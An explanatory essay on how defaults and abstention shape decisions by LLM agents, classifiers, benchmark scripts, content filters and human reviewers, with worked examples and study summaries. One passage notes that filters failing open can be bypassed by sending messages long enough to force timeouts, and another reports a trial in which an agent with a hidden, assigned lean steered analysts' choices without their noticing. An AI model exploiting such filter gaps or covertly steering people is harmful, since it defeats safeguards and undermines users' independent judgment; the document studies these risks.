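An *AI agent* is a language model that can take actions, such as clicking a button or placing an order. Agents encounter the defaults that companies designed for people. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight models in a game from an earlier experiment with people. The published version, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), covers 14 models.

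The player sees a table with two or five baskets and two or five types of prize. Each type has a known value in points, and the values always add up to 30. The number of prizes of each type in each basket is hidden, but the player can reveal it. The player then picks a basket and earns the value of its prizes minus 2 points for each number revealed.

In half of the rounds, the game first offers a default basket, which the player can accept or decline. The default is the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. Suppose there are two baskets:

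| Basket | Prize A | Prize B | Total prizes | Payoff if A = 15, B = 15 | Payoff if A = 10, B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 8 | 3 | 11 | 165 | 140 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 135 | 160 |

When all prizes have the same value, the default is always the best basket. When the values differ, the default can be worse than another basket, but it still tends to be better than a random one because it contains more prizes.

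Without the offer, people chose the basket that would have been the default 51% of the time, and most models did so about as often. With the offer, people chose it 88% of the time. The results for the models in the 2026 version fall into two groups:

| Player | Chose the default when offered |
|---|---|
| People | 88% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku, o3 Mini | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5 Mini | 99% |
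| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 | No significant difference from people |

A player can decline the offer of the default basket and still choose that basket later. In the 2025 version, Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the offer unless its prompt included examples of human play. After looking at the hidden numbers, it still chose the default basket about as often as people did. An evaluator who counted only accepted offers would have wrongly concluded that the model never chose the default.

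The models that always accepted the default did well. When no default was offered, GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points, less than the 150 that random choices would earn, because it spent points revealing too many numbers. When one was offered, it averaged 179.5. GPT-4o, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku earned the same amount, as expected of players that accept every default without revealing any numbers. People averaged 175, and Cherep and colleagues put the best achievable average at about 184.

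Accepting the default was therefore usually a good decision in this game, and a 100% acceptance rate is not by itself evidence of a flaw. A more careful player would accept the offer when the prizes have similar values and look first when they differ, but would gain only a few points per round. In the 2025 version, people didn't distinguish well either. They accepted the default equally often whether or not it was the best basket, although they accepted it less often overall than most of the models did.

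Another part of the study suggests how the same readiness to accept would affect earnings if the offered option were no better than the rest. The game suggested a random basket and revealed one of its large numbers for free. When the suggestion came at the start of a round, people chose that basket 35% of the time, and eight of the 14 models chose it significantly more often. People earned about as much with suggestions as without, while most models still earned less than people. A suggestion is not a default, because the player still has to select the basket, but the comparison shows why an evaluator needs to know how the designers picked the option.

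More reasoning made models less likely to follow the default. GPT-5 chose the default basket 99% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting. At the medium setting, it chose the default less often than people did, but the cost was more than 100 times as high. The extra spending gains little in a game where accepting the default without looking earns nearly the maximum. It may be worthwhile where a shop or supplier sets defaults in its own interest.

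### Shopping agents and preselected groceries

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) removed the default's built-in advantage. They built an online grocery store where 3,600 agents, each using a web browser, shopped for a dinner with friends. The agents chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk, bread and tomatoes. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran the agents, half of them with reasoning off and half with it set to high.

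For a third of the agents, the store preselected one product in each category. Half of these agents saw one set of products preselected and the other half saw the alternatives, so any difference in quality or appeal cancelled out. If the default had no effect, agents should have ended up with the preselected product 50% of the time. They did so 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning.

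These averages also limit how much the agents' own preferences could have mattered. Suppose that, without a default, every agent would have chosen the same six products. If agents without reasoning always kept those products when the store preselected them, they must have kept the less popular alternatives 84% of the time to average 92%. With high reasoning, the figure is 72%. Both figures would be higher if the agents did not always keep the popular products. So the default did more than settle choices between products that the agents found equally good.

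Still, keeping a preselected product was not clearly a mistake. The user had asked the agent to pick its preferred products but had not mentioned brand, taste or price. If both milks suit the user, either choice is fine. The problem is that the shop makes the choice and could preselect whatever earns it the most. Thousands of choices that hardly matter to any single customer could then shift a lot of money towards one supplier.

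Individual models differed widely from the average. Reasoning reduced the rate for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from 84% to 48%, so the default no longer had a noticeable effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the preselected product in almost every case. Smaller models followed defaults more than larger models from the same companies, but this pattern is tentative because each group had only three models.

Reasoning did not reduce every kind of influence on the agents. When the store instead marked one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. A satisfaction rating can be a good reason to buy something, so a model that thinks longer may sensibly give it more weight. Reasoning may have weakened the effect of a ticked box because the box gives little information about the product.

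Halimeh and colleagues adapted an experiment on people and report that the agents responded more strongly to both influences than the people had. Their store was simulated and had only two products per category, so the results do not show how often agents would keep a default that conflicts with a clear instruction, such as "buy the cheapest milk".

### The sentence next to the default

An agent's response can also depend on how the interface describes the default. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models in two four-player games. Each model made one decision without knowing what the others did.

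In the first game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. The reward per token falls as the group takes more, and the resource collapses if the total exceeds 92. In the second game, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens to a common project. The project succeeds if contributions total at least 60. Otherwise, the players lose what they contributed.

The prompt filled in a default number and added one of four sentences about it, all of which left the model free to pick another number. The researchers measured the *net pull* of the default, which is the probability that the model gives the default number minus the probability that it gives the same number without a default. If a model takes 18 tokens with probability 10% without a default and 80% with 18 filled in, the net pull is 0.70. The table shows averages over all models and default numbers.

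| What the sentence said | Taking from the resource | Contributing to the project |
|---|---|---|
| The value is preselected, and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The value is pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The value is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests the value; choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

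The third sentence, which most clearly invites the model to choose freely, produced the weakest pull in both games. Compared with the first sentence, calling the number a suggestion from the system increased the pull in the first game but reduced it in the second. If models treated a default as a recommendation, the word "suggests" should have increased the pull in both games, so endorsement alone cannot explain the results. Physical effort is an even less likely explanation, because the model had to write a number either way.

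Some defaults in the first game were sensible. If all four players take 11 tokens, the total of 44 is close to the best result for the group. Taking 18 is close to each player's best response if the others also take 18. A default of 26 has no such justification, because if all four players took 26, the total would be 104 and the resource would collapse. The next table gives the probability that a model took exactly 26 tokens when that was the default, with the four sentences in the same order.

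| Model | Preselected | Pre-filled | Select whatever you prefer | System suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Depending on one sentence, Qwen3.5-9B either never followed a harmful default or followed it nine times out of ten. A test with only one wording could therefore have classified it as very cautious or very compliant.

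Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model. The table only partly supports this. Wording had a large effect on some models, but GPT-5.1 almost always took 26 and Llama almost never did, regardless of the wording. In the second game, GPT-5.4 and Gemma barely responded to any default.

The researchers also found that defaults had a stronger pull when they differed from the number the model was most likely to choose anyway. With the first sentence, the average pull in the first game was 0.58 for these defaults and 0.25 for defaults that matched that number. Some of this difference comes from how pull is measured. If a model already chooses 18 with a probability of 0.80, a default of 18 can add at most 0.20.

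Defaults influenced the models less when the only options were 0, 15 and 30 than when the models could choose any whole number up to 30. A long list of similar options contains more near-ties, and a default can settle them.

The study tested the GPT models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and included only models that report their word probabilities, which excluded Claude and Gemini. It also covers only first decisions. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a default initially changed how much people took from a shared resource, but the effect faded over repeated rounds after the researchers removed the default. The effect has no chance to fade when a model makes only one purchase or files only one form.

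### Missing values in decision trees

Programmers also set defaults for when a value is missing or a step fails. The software applies these defaults automatically, whereas an agent in a shop can decline a default option.

A *decision tree* sorts cases through a series of checks on their features. Suppose the company's model checks whether an applicant has more than five years of experience, and gives a score of 0.9 for yes and 0.4 for no. Bilal has eight years of experience but left the field blank. The tree has no value to check, yet it has to send Bilal down one of the two branches.

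According to the scikit-learn documentation, when some values were missing in the training data, the software tries sending those cases down each branch of a tree and keeps the direction that separates the training examples better. If both directions are equally good, missing values go to the right-hand branch. If no values were missing during training, the tree sends a missing value to the branch that received more training examples.

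Suppose 70 of 100 applicants in the training data had five years of experience or less, and none had left the field blank. The tree then sends Bilal, whose field is blank, down the larger branch, where he scores 0.4, although his actual experience would have given him 0.9. He no longer ties with Amara, so the pipeline never reaches the tie-break rule or the recruiter. Nothing in the score shows that his experience was missing.

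Sending missing values to the larger branch is a reasonable guess if blanks occur at random. It works badly if a particular group tends to leave the field blank, such as people whose experience abroad doesn't fit the form. Using training data to learn which branch to choose can help, but only if blanks have the same causes in that data as in later use.

### Benchmark answers that a script cannot read

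A similar problem arises when scripts grade language models on multiple-choice questions. The model writes a paragraph, and the script searches it for a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". If the model phrases its answer differently or reaches its output limit, the script may find no letter. When this happens, the scoring script published with MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, picks an option at random and marks it correct if it matches the answer key.

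To see how this affects a score, suppose a test has 1,000 questions with ten options each. The script can read 900 of a model's answers, 630 of them correct, and needs a default for the other 100.

| Treatment of unreadable answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 630 / 900 | 70% |
| Guess at random | (630 + 10) / 1,000 | 64% on average |
| Count them as wrong | 630 / 1,000 | 63% |

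In general, if the script can read a share *c* of the answers, a share *a* of those is correct, and there are *k* options, random guessing gives an expected score of:

*ca* + (1 − *c*)/*k*

Suppose a second model gives only readable answers, and 66% of them are correct. It would rank below the first model if the script left out unreadable answers, and above it under the other two rules. None of the first model's three scores is necessarily its true accuracy. If its unreadable answers are correct as often as its readable ones, a better search phrase would raise its score from 64% to 70% without any change to the model.

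Leaving out unreadable answers can make the test easier, because a model may be more likely to ramble or run out of space on hard questions. Counting them as wrong makes sense if users need answers in a fixed format, but the score then mixes the ability to follow a format with knowledge of the subject.

Random guessing makes failures harder to notice. A model whose answers the script can never read would score about 10%, the same as a model that guesses every answer. A fixed random seed makes the result repeatable, but if the script resets the seed before every guess, it picks the same position each time for questions with the same number of options. The score then depends on how often the correct answer is in that position. Reporting the number of unreadable answers with the score would let readers work out the result under each rule.

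### Filters that fail open or closed

Many chat services use a filter, often a separate model, to check messages for harmful content. If the filter crashes or takes too long, the service needs a rule for handling unchecked messages. The filter *fails open* if the service lets them through and *fails closed* if it blocks them.

Suppose a service handles one million messages a day, 1% of them harmful, and the filter fails on 0.5% of messages regardless of their content. That leaves 5,000 unchecked messages, of which about 50 are harmful. Failing open lets those 50 through, and failing closed blocks about 4,950 harmless ones. Which is worse depends on the harm each does. Delaying a recipe does little harm compared with letting through instructions for a weapon, but blocking messages on a crisis line could itself be dangerous.

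The calculation changes if people can cause the failure. If very long messages make the filter time out, someone who wants to avoid it can send them, and the share of harmful content among unchecked messages will be far above 1%. A filter that fails open offers little protection against such a person, however accurate it is on the messages it checks.

According to Microsoft's documentation, if the content filter in its Azure OpenAI service is down or cannot finish in time, the request still goes through without filtering. The response then includes an error message from the filter, but developers will only find out that no filtering took place if their software checks for that message.

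## What happens to cases a model declines

A filter that crashes leaves messages unchecked by accident, but developers also build models to decline cases on purpose, because a doubtful answer can do more harm than a late one. A fraud model, for example, may clear most payments and hold those it can't classify with confidence. Each held payment then goes to a default rule, another model or a member of staff, and the result for the customer depends on that next step as much as on the fraud model.

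### When declining costs less than answering

The simplest way to make a model abstain is a confidence threshold, such as the 0.9 that sent 44% of GLiDE's cases elsewhere.

In 1970 the pattern recognition researcher C. K. Chow showed where to set the threshold for declining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for declining. Let *p* be the probability of the most likely option.

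- Answering with that option is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*.
- Declining costs *c*, whatever the right answer is.

Answering is at least as cheap as declining if 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, which is the same as:

*p* ≥ 1 − *c*

The software should accept an answer if its probability *p* is at least 1 − *c*, which is 0.9 when *c* is 0.1 and 0.7 when *c* is 0.3. If *p* is exactly 1 − *c*, accepting and declining are tied, and this rule means accepting the model's answer.

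The rule also implies that abstention is pointless when the penalty for declining is high enough. With two options, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the expected penalty for answering is never more than 0.5. If the penalty for declining is higher than that, the model should always answer. With *k* options, the limit is 1 − 1/*k*.

Chow's rule takes *c* as given, but *c* depends on what happens to a case after the model declines it. The next step makes mistakes too, and may take time or money. If it is wrong with probability *e* and costs *s* to run, as a fraction of the cost of an error, then *c* = *e* + *s*. For example, if a reviewer is wrong on 15% of declined cases and a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, then *c* is 0.20 and the threshold should be 0.80.

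Suppose the company replaces the reviewer with a default that costs nothing to run but is wrong half the time. This raises *c* to 0.5, so the model should answer every yes/no question. If nobody changes the threshold, the model will keep declining cases at 0.75, even though it would answer them more accurately than the default.

### The same 200 cases with three next steps

For example, a model might receive 1,000 cases, answer 800 of them with 40 errors, and decline the other 200. The table shows the results for two possible next steps, and for a version of the model that has to answer every case.

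| What happens to the 200 cases | Errors among the 200 | Errors in all 1,000 | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default settles them and is wrong on half | 100 | 140 | 14% |
| A reviewer settles them and is wrong on 15% | 30 | 70 | 7% |
| The model has to answer and is wrong on 25% | 50 | 90 | 9% |

In the first two rows, the developer can truthfully report an error rate of 5% on the cases the model answered (40 out of 800). But the pipeline with the default makes twice as many errors as the other, and more than a model that never abstains. The model was right to be less sure about the 200 cases it declined, but the default was wrong more often on them than the model would have been.

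In general:

Total error = coverage × error on answered cases + (1 − coverage) × error of the next step

Abstention reduces total error only if the next step does better than the model would have done on the same cases. In this example, the next step's error rate has to be below 25%. A reviewer's record on ordinary cases is a poor guide to that rate, because the model declines the hard ones. If this reviewer is wrong on 15% of ordinary cases but 30% of the declined ones, total error is 10%, and the company would have made fewer errors by letting the model decide every case.

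A fact-checking experiment shows the same effect with real models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on 300 claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information". A small model was right on 186 claims. A model from the same family with three times as many parameters was right on 156, because it declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

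The researchers also built a stricter procedure called a Tribunal, in which some models propose quotations as evidence, another checks them, and ordinary code derives a verdict if enough evidence remains. On its own, the Tribunal abstained on almost half the claims, so it was right on only 153 to 164, depending on which models filled the roles. Another set-up used the small model's verdict whenever the Tribunal reached none, and it was right on 195.

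Asking the small model five times and taking the majority verdict did about as well, with 196 correct, at a similar cost. If that vote is tied, the software records "not enough information". A reader who sees this verdict can't tell whether the evidence was thin or the five runs disagreed about good evidence.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

A threshold works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to answers that are right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 will accept all of them.

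Even a ranking of cases by confidence can mislead. Suppose a model's answers fall into three groups:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 100 | 80 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software accepts all 300 answers, and 77% of them are correct. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases accuracy to 85%, but raising it to 0.9 reduces accuracy to 80%, because the software discards a group that was more accurate than the one it keeps. Doku calls this an "inversion zone" and proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no inversion zones. The proof treats accuracy above the lower threshold as a weighted average of the accuracy of the answers that the higher threshold keeps and the accuracy of those it removes, so removing a better-than-average group lowers accuracy.

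Doku finds that whether a confidence measure works depends on why the model is uncertain. The number of past ratings is a good measure when a recommender has little data on a new user, but a bad one when tastes have changed, because it assigns high confidence to a user with hundreds of old ratings. On film ratings split by date, declining cases with few ratings produced three drops in accuracy as the threshold rose, as many as declining cases at random. Measures that used recent activity or disagreement among several models reduced this to one or two.

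Two models with the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the agent reads a patient's record, decides whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. A policy then uses the available signals to accept the verdict or send it to a clinician. The researchers chose the cheapest policy that met a target on one set of cases and tested it on new ones.

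Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Sonnet 5 would therefore need 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 audits, even though the two agents are almost equally accurate alone. An agent needs less review if more of its errors are in the cases it marks as uncertain. The percentages depend on how the researchers modelled human oversight, so they are more useful for comparing the agents than for predicting a hospital's workload.

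### Learning to defer

Using the same penalty *c* for every case assumes that the next decision-maker does equally well on all of them. But people have strengths and weaknesses, which may differ from the model's. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, which replaces the fixed penalty with the actual performance of whoever decides next. Pavlíček and colleagues note that a fixed penalty is the special case in which that decision-maker's expected loss is the same for every case.

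Suppose a model checks whether job applicants meet a formal requirement, and a recruiter reviews the cases it declines to decide. The table compares a threshold of 0.80 with a rule that gives each case to the model or the recruiter, whichever is more likely to be right. The comparison does not include the cost of the recruiter's time.

| Type of application | Model is right | Recruiter is right | Threshold of 0.80 | Learning to defer |
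|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign certificate | 70% | 95% | Recruiter | Recruiter |
| Long list of short contracts | 70% | 60% | Recruiter | Model |
| Unusual job title | 85% | 95% | Model | Recruiter |
| Standard CV | 95% | 90% | Model | Model |

The threshold sends short contracts to a recruiter, who handles them worse than the model does, perhaps because adding up dates is tedious. It leaves unusual job titles to the model, although the recruiter would have handled them better.

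Putting this rule into a trained model is difficult, because training works by small adjustments and a case either goes to the recruiter or doesn't. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a training method that solves this problem. It adds "defer" to the model's list of answers and uses past cases for which both the right answer and the person's answer are known. For each case, training reduces the following loss:

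−log *p*<sub>right</sub> − *m* log *p*<sub>defer</sub>

Here *p*<sub>right</sub> is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and *p*<sub>defer</sub> is the probability it gives to deferring. The variable *m* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not, so deferring earns credit only on cases the person got right.

To see why this works, take all cases of one type. Let *η<sub>i</sub>* be the share in which answer *i* is right, and let *r* be the share in which the person is right. The average loss is smallest when the model's outputs are proportional to these shares:

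- *p<sub>i</sub>* = *η<sub>i</sub>* / (1 + *r*)
- *p*<sub>defer</sub> = *r* / (1 + *r*)

All the outputs have the same denominator, so "defer" has the highest output exactly when *r* is greater than every *η<sub>i</sub>*. For the foreign certificates, the shares are 0.70 and 0.30 for the two answers and 0.95 for the recruiter. The ideal outputs are about 0.36, 0.15 and 0.49, so the software defers. If the person and the model are equally good, "defer" ties with the top answer, and the order of the outputs in the list determines who decides.

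The method needs a record of people's decisions on many cases, including cases the model would normally have handled itself. It learns about the particular people in that record, so if the experienced recruiter leaves and a trainee takes over, the model will continue to defer as if the old recruiter were still there. The rule as stated also doesn't limit workload, so it may defer more cases than the staff can read carefully, and hurried reviewers will no longer match the accuracy that justified the deferrals.

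### When the fallback is an option on the list

Some models have "don't decide" as an ordinary option. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) presents a model that answers YES, NO or TBD. The model learned to recognize unclear cases from training examples labeled TBD. It was 82.6% accurate on 44,597 test cases, counting a correct TBD as a success even though the case is still open. The company that uses the model decides whether TBD leads to human review, a set of rules, a search for more evidence or some other fallback.

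A *typed decision model* works with any list of options that a developer supplies. It must return one of them, so the software never receives an unreadable answer, but it can still return the wrong one. In October 2026, Xie and colleagues tested whether such models choose the fallback when they should. The test works as follows:

1. The model receives a question such as "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?", 15 categories and a fallback called "Other". One of the categories is "distance", which is the right choice.
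2. The researchers replace "distance" with "mountain" in the same slot. The question hasn't changed, but "Other" is now the right choice.
3. They repeat both versions with a different definition of "Other". The first definition lists every category that "Other" covers. The second says that "Other" covers all categories without an option of their own. Both mean the same thing.

One of the models, Intern-Decision, had correctly classified 329 of 500 questions in a separate task. On these 329, with the second definition, it was 97.9% accurate when the right category was on the list but only 23.1% accurate when the right choice was "Other". For the Denver question, it chose "mountain".

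This is an extreme result for one model, one dataset and one definition. The next table covers all four models in the main test on all 500 questions in that dataset, TREC50. The first column of results gives the range over the two definitions, and the last gives the share of questions a model got right in all four versions.

| Model | Right category on the list | "Other" is right, definition lists categories | "Other" is right, definition excludes categories | Right in all four versions |
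|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-Decision | 80–84% | 59.4% | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| JevK5 | 83–85% | 57.8% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| SemIf | 82–83% | 72.8% | 60.4% | 45.6% |
| Kev | 84–88% | 88.0% | 74.0% | 64.0% |

The four models are about equally accurate when the right category is on the list, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal how much they differ in using the fallback. Kev did better still on the two other datasets, with 80% and 81% of inputs right in all four versions. When the researchers gave Kev the name of the correct category instead of a customer's message to a bank, it handled both the regular and the fallback version correctly for more than 98% of inputs under either definition, so a model of this size can follow the rule.

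Having the category was not enough for JevK5 to choose "Other" reliably. On TREC50, the model was right every time the category had its own option, even with the question still in the prompt. When "Other" was the right answer, the model chose it in 71.1% of cases with the first definition and 14.8% with the second.

The position of the fallback also mattered, as the order of answers does for AI judges. The researchers moved "Other" to different places in JevK5's list and compared the two definitions on a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. With "Other" first, the model found it 41.4 percentage points less often under the second definition than under the first. With "Other" eleventh, the model found it 35.2 points more often under the second definition. The average difference over four positions was 0.3 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that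 the wording made no difference.

The models did even worse with Xie and colleagues' rule for when to hand a question to a slower model. The rule compares quality and cost, much as Chow's rule does. The researchers posed each question with two weights on cost that called for different choices, and none of the four models got both choices right for any question. Two of them never deferred to the slower model. When the prompt also included the result of the calculation, Kev and JevK5 chose correctly every time.

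This suggests leaving the rule to ordinary code. For example, the model can name the category from the full list, and a program can look up whether that category has its own option. With this method, Intern-Decision handled both versions of a TREC50 question correctly 65.8% of the time, compared with 21.0% when it chose directly under the second definition. It still sent 22.8% of questions to "Other" when their category had its own option, because it had named the wrong category.

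The calculation with 200 declined cases does not include missed fallbacks. The question about Denver goes to the wrong department as a normal decision and never reaches a reviewer who would have spotted the mistake.

### Unequal effects across groups

A model may decline cases from some groups more often than from others. For example, Cooper and colleagues' method declined men's cases more often in an income dataset. A model may also be less reliable for some groups when it does answer.

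In 2021 Erik Jones and colleagues reported tests on five datasets of image and text classifiers that abstained when their confidence fell below a threshold. As the threshold rose, average accuracy on the remaining cases improved, but accuracy gaps between groups often grew, and accuracy fell for some groups.

A misleading shortcut is one reason a higher confidence threshold can make a model less accurate on the cases it still answers. Suppose most training photos of waterbirds show water in the background. A model may learn to identify waterbirds by the water, and will then misclassify waterbirds on land with high confidence. A higher threshold keeps these errors and removes lower-confidence answers that were often right.

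In this example, two groups have 500 people each. In group A, the model answers 400 cases with 20 errors and would be wrong on 40 of the 100 it declines. In group B, it answers 200 with 80 errors and would be wrong on 90 of the 300 it declines.

| What the error rate covers | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, model has to answer | 12% | 34% | 22 points |
| Only the cases the model answers | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
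| All cases, default wrong on half of the declined ones | 14% | 46% | 32 points |
| All cases, reviewer wrong on 15% of the declined ones | 7% | 25% | 18 points |

Abstention reduces the average error rate on answered cases from 23% to 17% but raises group B's from 34% to 40%, which a developer who checks only the average would miss. Whether people in group B are worse off overall depends on what happens to the declined cases. A good reviewer lowers their total error rate to 25% and narrows the gap between groups, while a poor default raises it to 46%.

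The example assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate for both groups. If the reviewer is biased against group B, then deferring 60% of that group's cases exposes more of its members to the bias. Madras and colleagues included the next decision-maker in training with this problem in mind, because a model trained to account for the reviewer's errors can decide some of these cases itself.

Researchers have also proposed remedies that change the model itself. Jones and colleagues trained models to do well on the group with the highest error, which made accuracy more equal before any abstention. With these models, raising the threshold helped every group. A method by Joshua Lee and colleagues, also from 2021, aims to make a given score mean the same chance of being right in every group. Both methods require group labels for the training examples at some stage, and many organisations don't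 collect this information or aren't allowed to use it.

None of these remedies equalises waiting time. In the example, 60% of group B waits for a review, compared with 20% of group A. For a loan or a medical referral, the delay may matter even if the final decision is right.

### What reviewers see when a case arrives

The analysis so far uses a fixed error rate for the reviewer. In practice, reviewers decide differently depending on what the software shows them about a case.

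In 2022 Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested how people judge wildlife camera images that a system defers to them. The system answered the other images itself. The researchers varied whether people were told that the system had deferred an image and whether they saw the answer it would have given. People were most accurate when they knew about the deferral but did not see the system's answer.

People may look more carefully when they learn that the model deferred, but tend to agree with its answer if they see it. That answer is less reliable than usual on deferred cases, because the model declined them when its confidence was low. The experiment used only one task, so the best message for radiologists or loan officers could be different. But it does show that developers can't measure a reviewer's accuracy without the software and assume it will be the same with it.

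In the 1,000-case example, the reviewer working alone is wrong on 15% of the 200 declined cases, and the model would be wrong on 25%. Suppose the screen shows the model's best guess and the reviewer accepts it in a random half of those cases. The reviewer's error rate rises to 20%, or 40 errors instead of 30, and total error rises from 7% to 8%. If the reviewer always accepts the guess, total error is 9%, the same as if the model had never abstained, and the company has still paid for 200 reviews.

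Expertise may offer some protection. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Qianou Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and got less done as a result. Reviewers with a daily quota of cases may not have time to work this way.

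### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden lean

People often assume that experts who use an AI agent still make the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this assumption. The full results are in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin.

This trial bears on whether a person's review is independent of the software involved, which matters for every deferral. It doesn't measure how people handle declined cases, because the agent leaned towards one option and did not abstain.

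Fifty analysts with experience in estimating causes and effects spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate the benefit of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and recommend whether to extend it to more farms or end it. Along the way they faced four decisions with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

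- measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs;
- compare farms by adjusting for their differences or by looking at changes over time;
- cover all members of the cooperative or only the farms enrolled in the programme;
- weight farms by production or count each farm equally.

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

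The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent was also assigned a lean on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make the recommendation it favoured, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The four earlier analytical decisions may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

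Following the agent was not an error in the usual sense, because both options were defensible. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms might reasonably accept a colleague's suggestion too. But this can't explain every case. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. On 39% of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

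The more serious problem is that the result can mislead other people. A manager who receives the analysis will see a specialist's name and plausible reasons, but can't know that a coin flip settled most of the open choices, because the analyst doesn't know either.

The agent's influence may be more uniform outside the trial, where no coin flip assigns its lean. KIberblick reports that an agent without an assigned lean picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts work with the same agent, they may all settle open questions the same way, like the ten employers whose software always rejects Bilal. Readers could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

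In the trial, the researchers had told the agent to take sides, which probably made it more persuasive than an agent without such instructions. The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 analysts had begun. The effect on the four decisions is too large for chance to explain, but its size in everyday work is unknown.

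For declined cases, the influence could be weaker, because people have less reason to follow an output marked as uncertain, or stronger, because these cases are often close and reviewers may have no firm view of their own. Neither this trial nor the wildlife experiment shows which effect is larger for professional reviewers.

The trial's researchers suggest that an agent could ask for the expert's view before giving its own, or present the best case for each option. An organisation that defers cases to people can also measure how independently they decide by hiding the model's preferred answer on a random half of the deferred cases and comparing the two halves. If reviewers choose that answer 70% of the time when they can't see it and 90% when they can, the display changes about a fifth of their decisions. Comparing error rates between the halves would show whether those changes help.

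## Whether abstention removes the choice or moves it

When a model defers a case, a reviewer can decide it using information the model never had, or simply accept the suggestion on the screen. Only new information gives the pipeline a reason it lacked. Whether abstention removes the choice therefore depends partly on whether "the choice" means that some option takes effect or that something selects an option without a reason.

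### The case that abstention only moves the choice

A case ends in some outcome even if the model abstains and nobody acts. If a bank neither approves nor refuses a loan, the applicant goes without the money, just as they would after a refusal.

Someone also has to choose the score below which the model abstains. With a threshold of 0.9, a case scoring 0.899 goes to a reviewer and a case scoring 0.900 does not, although the difference may be noise. Adding an "unsure whether to abstain" category for scores from 0.85 to 0.95 would replace that one cutoff with two.

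Wherever the threshold is set, the model will treat some cases with nearly equal scores differently. Suppose scores rise in steps of 0.001, and the model abstains at 0.5 and answers at 1. Somewhere between these scores, an increase of 0.001 must switch the model from abstaining to answering.

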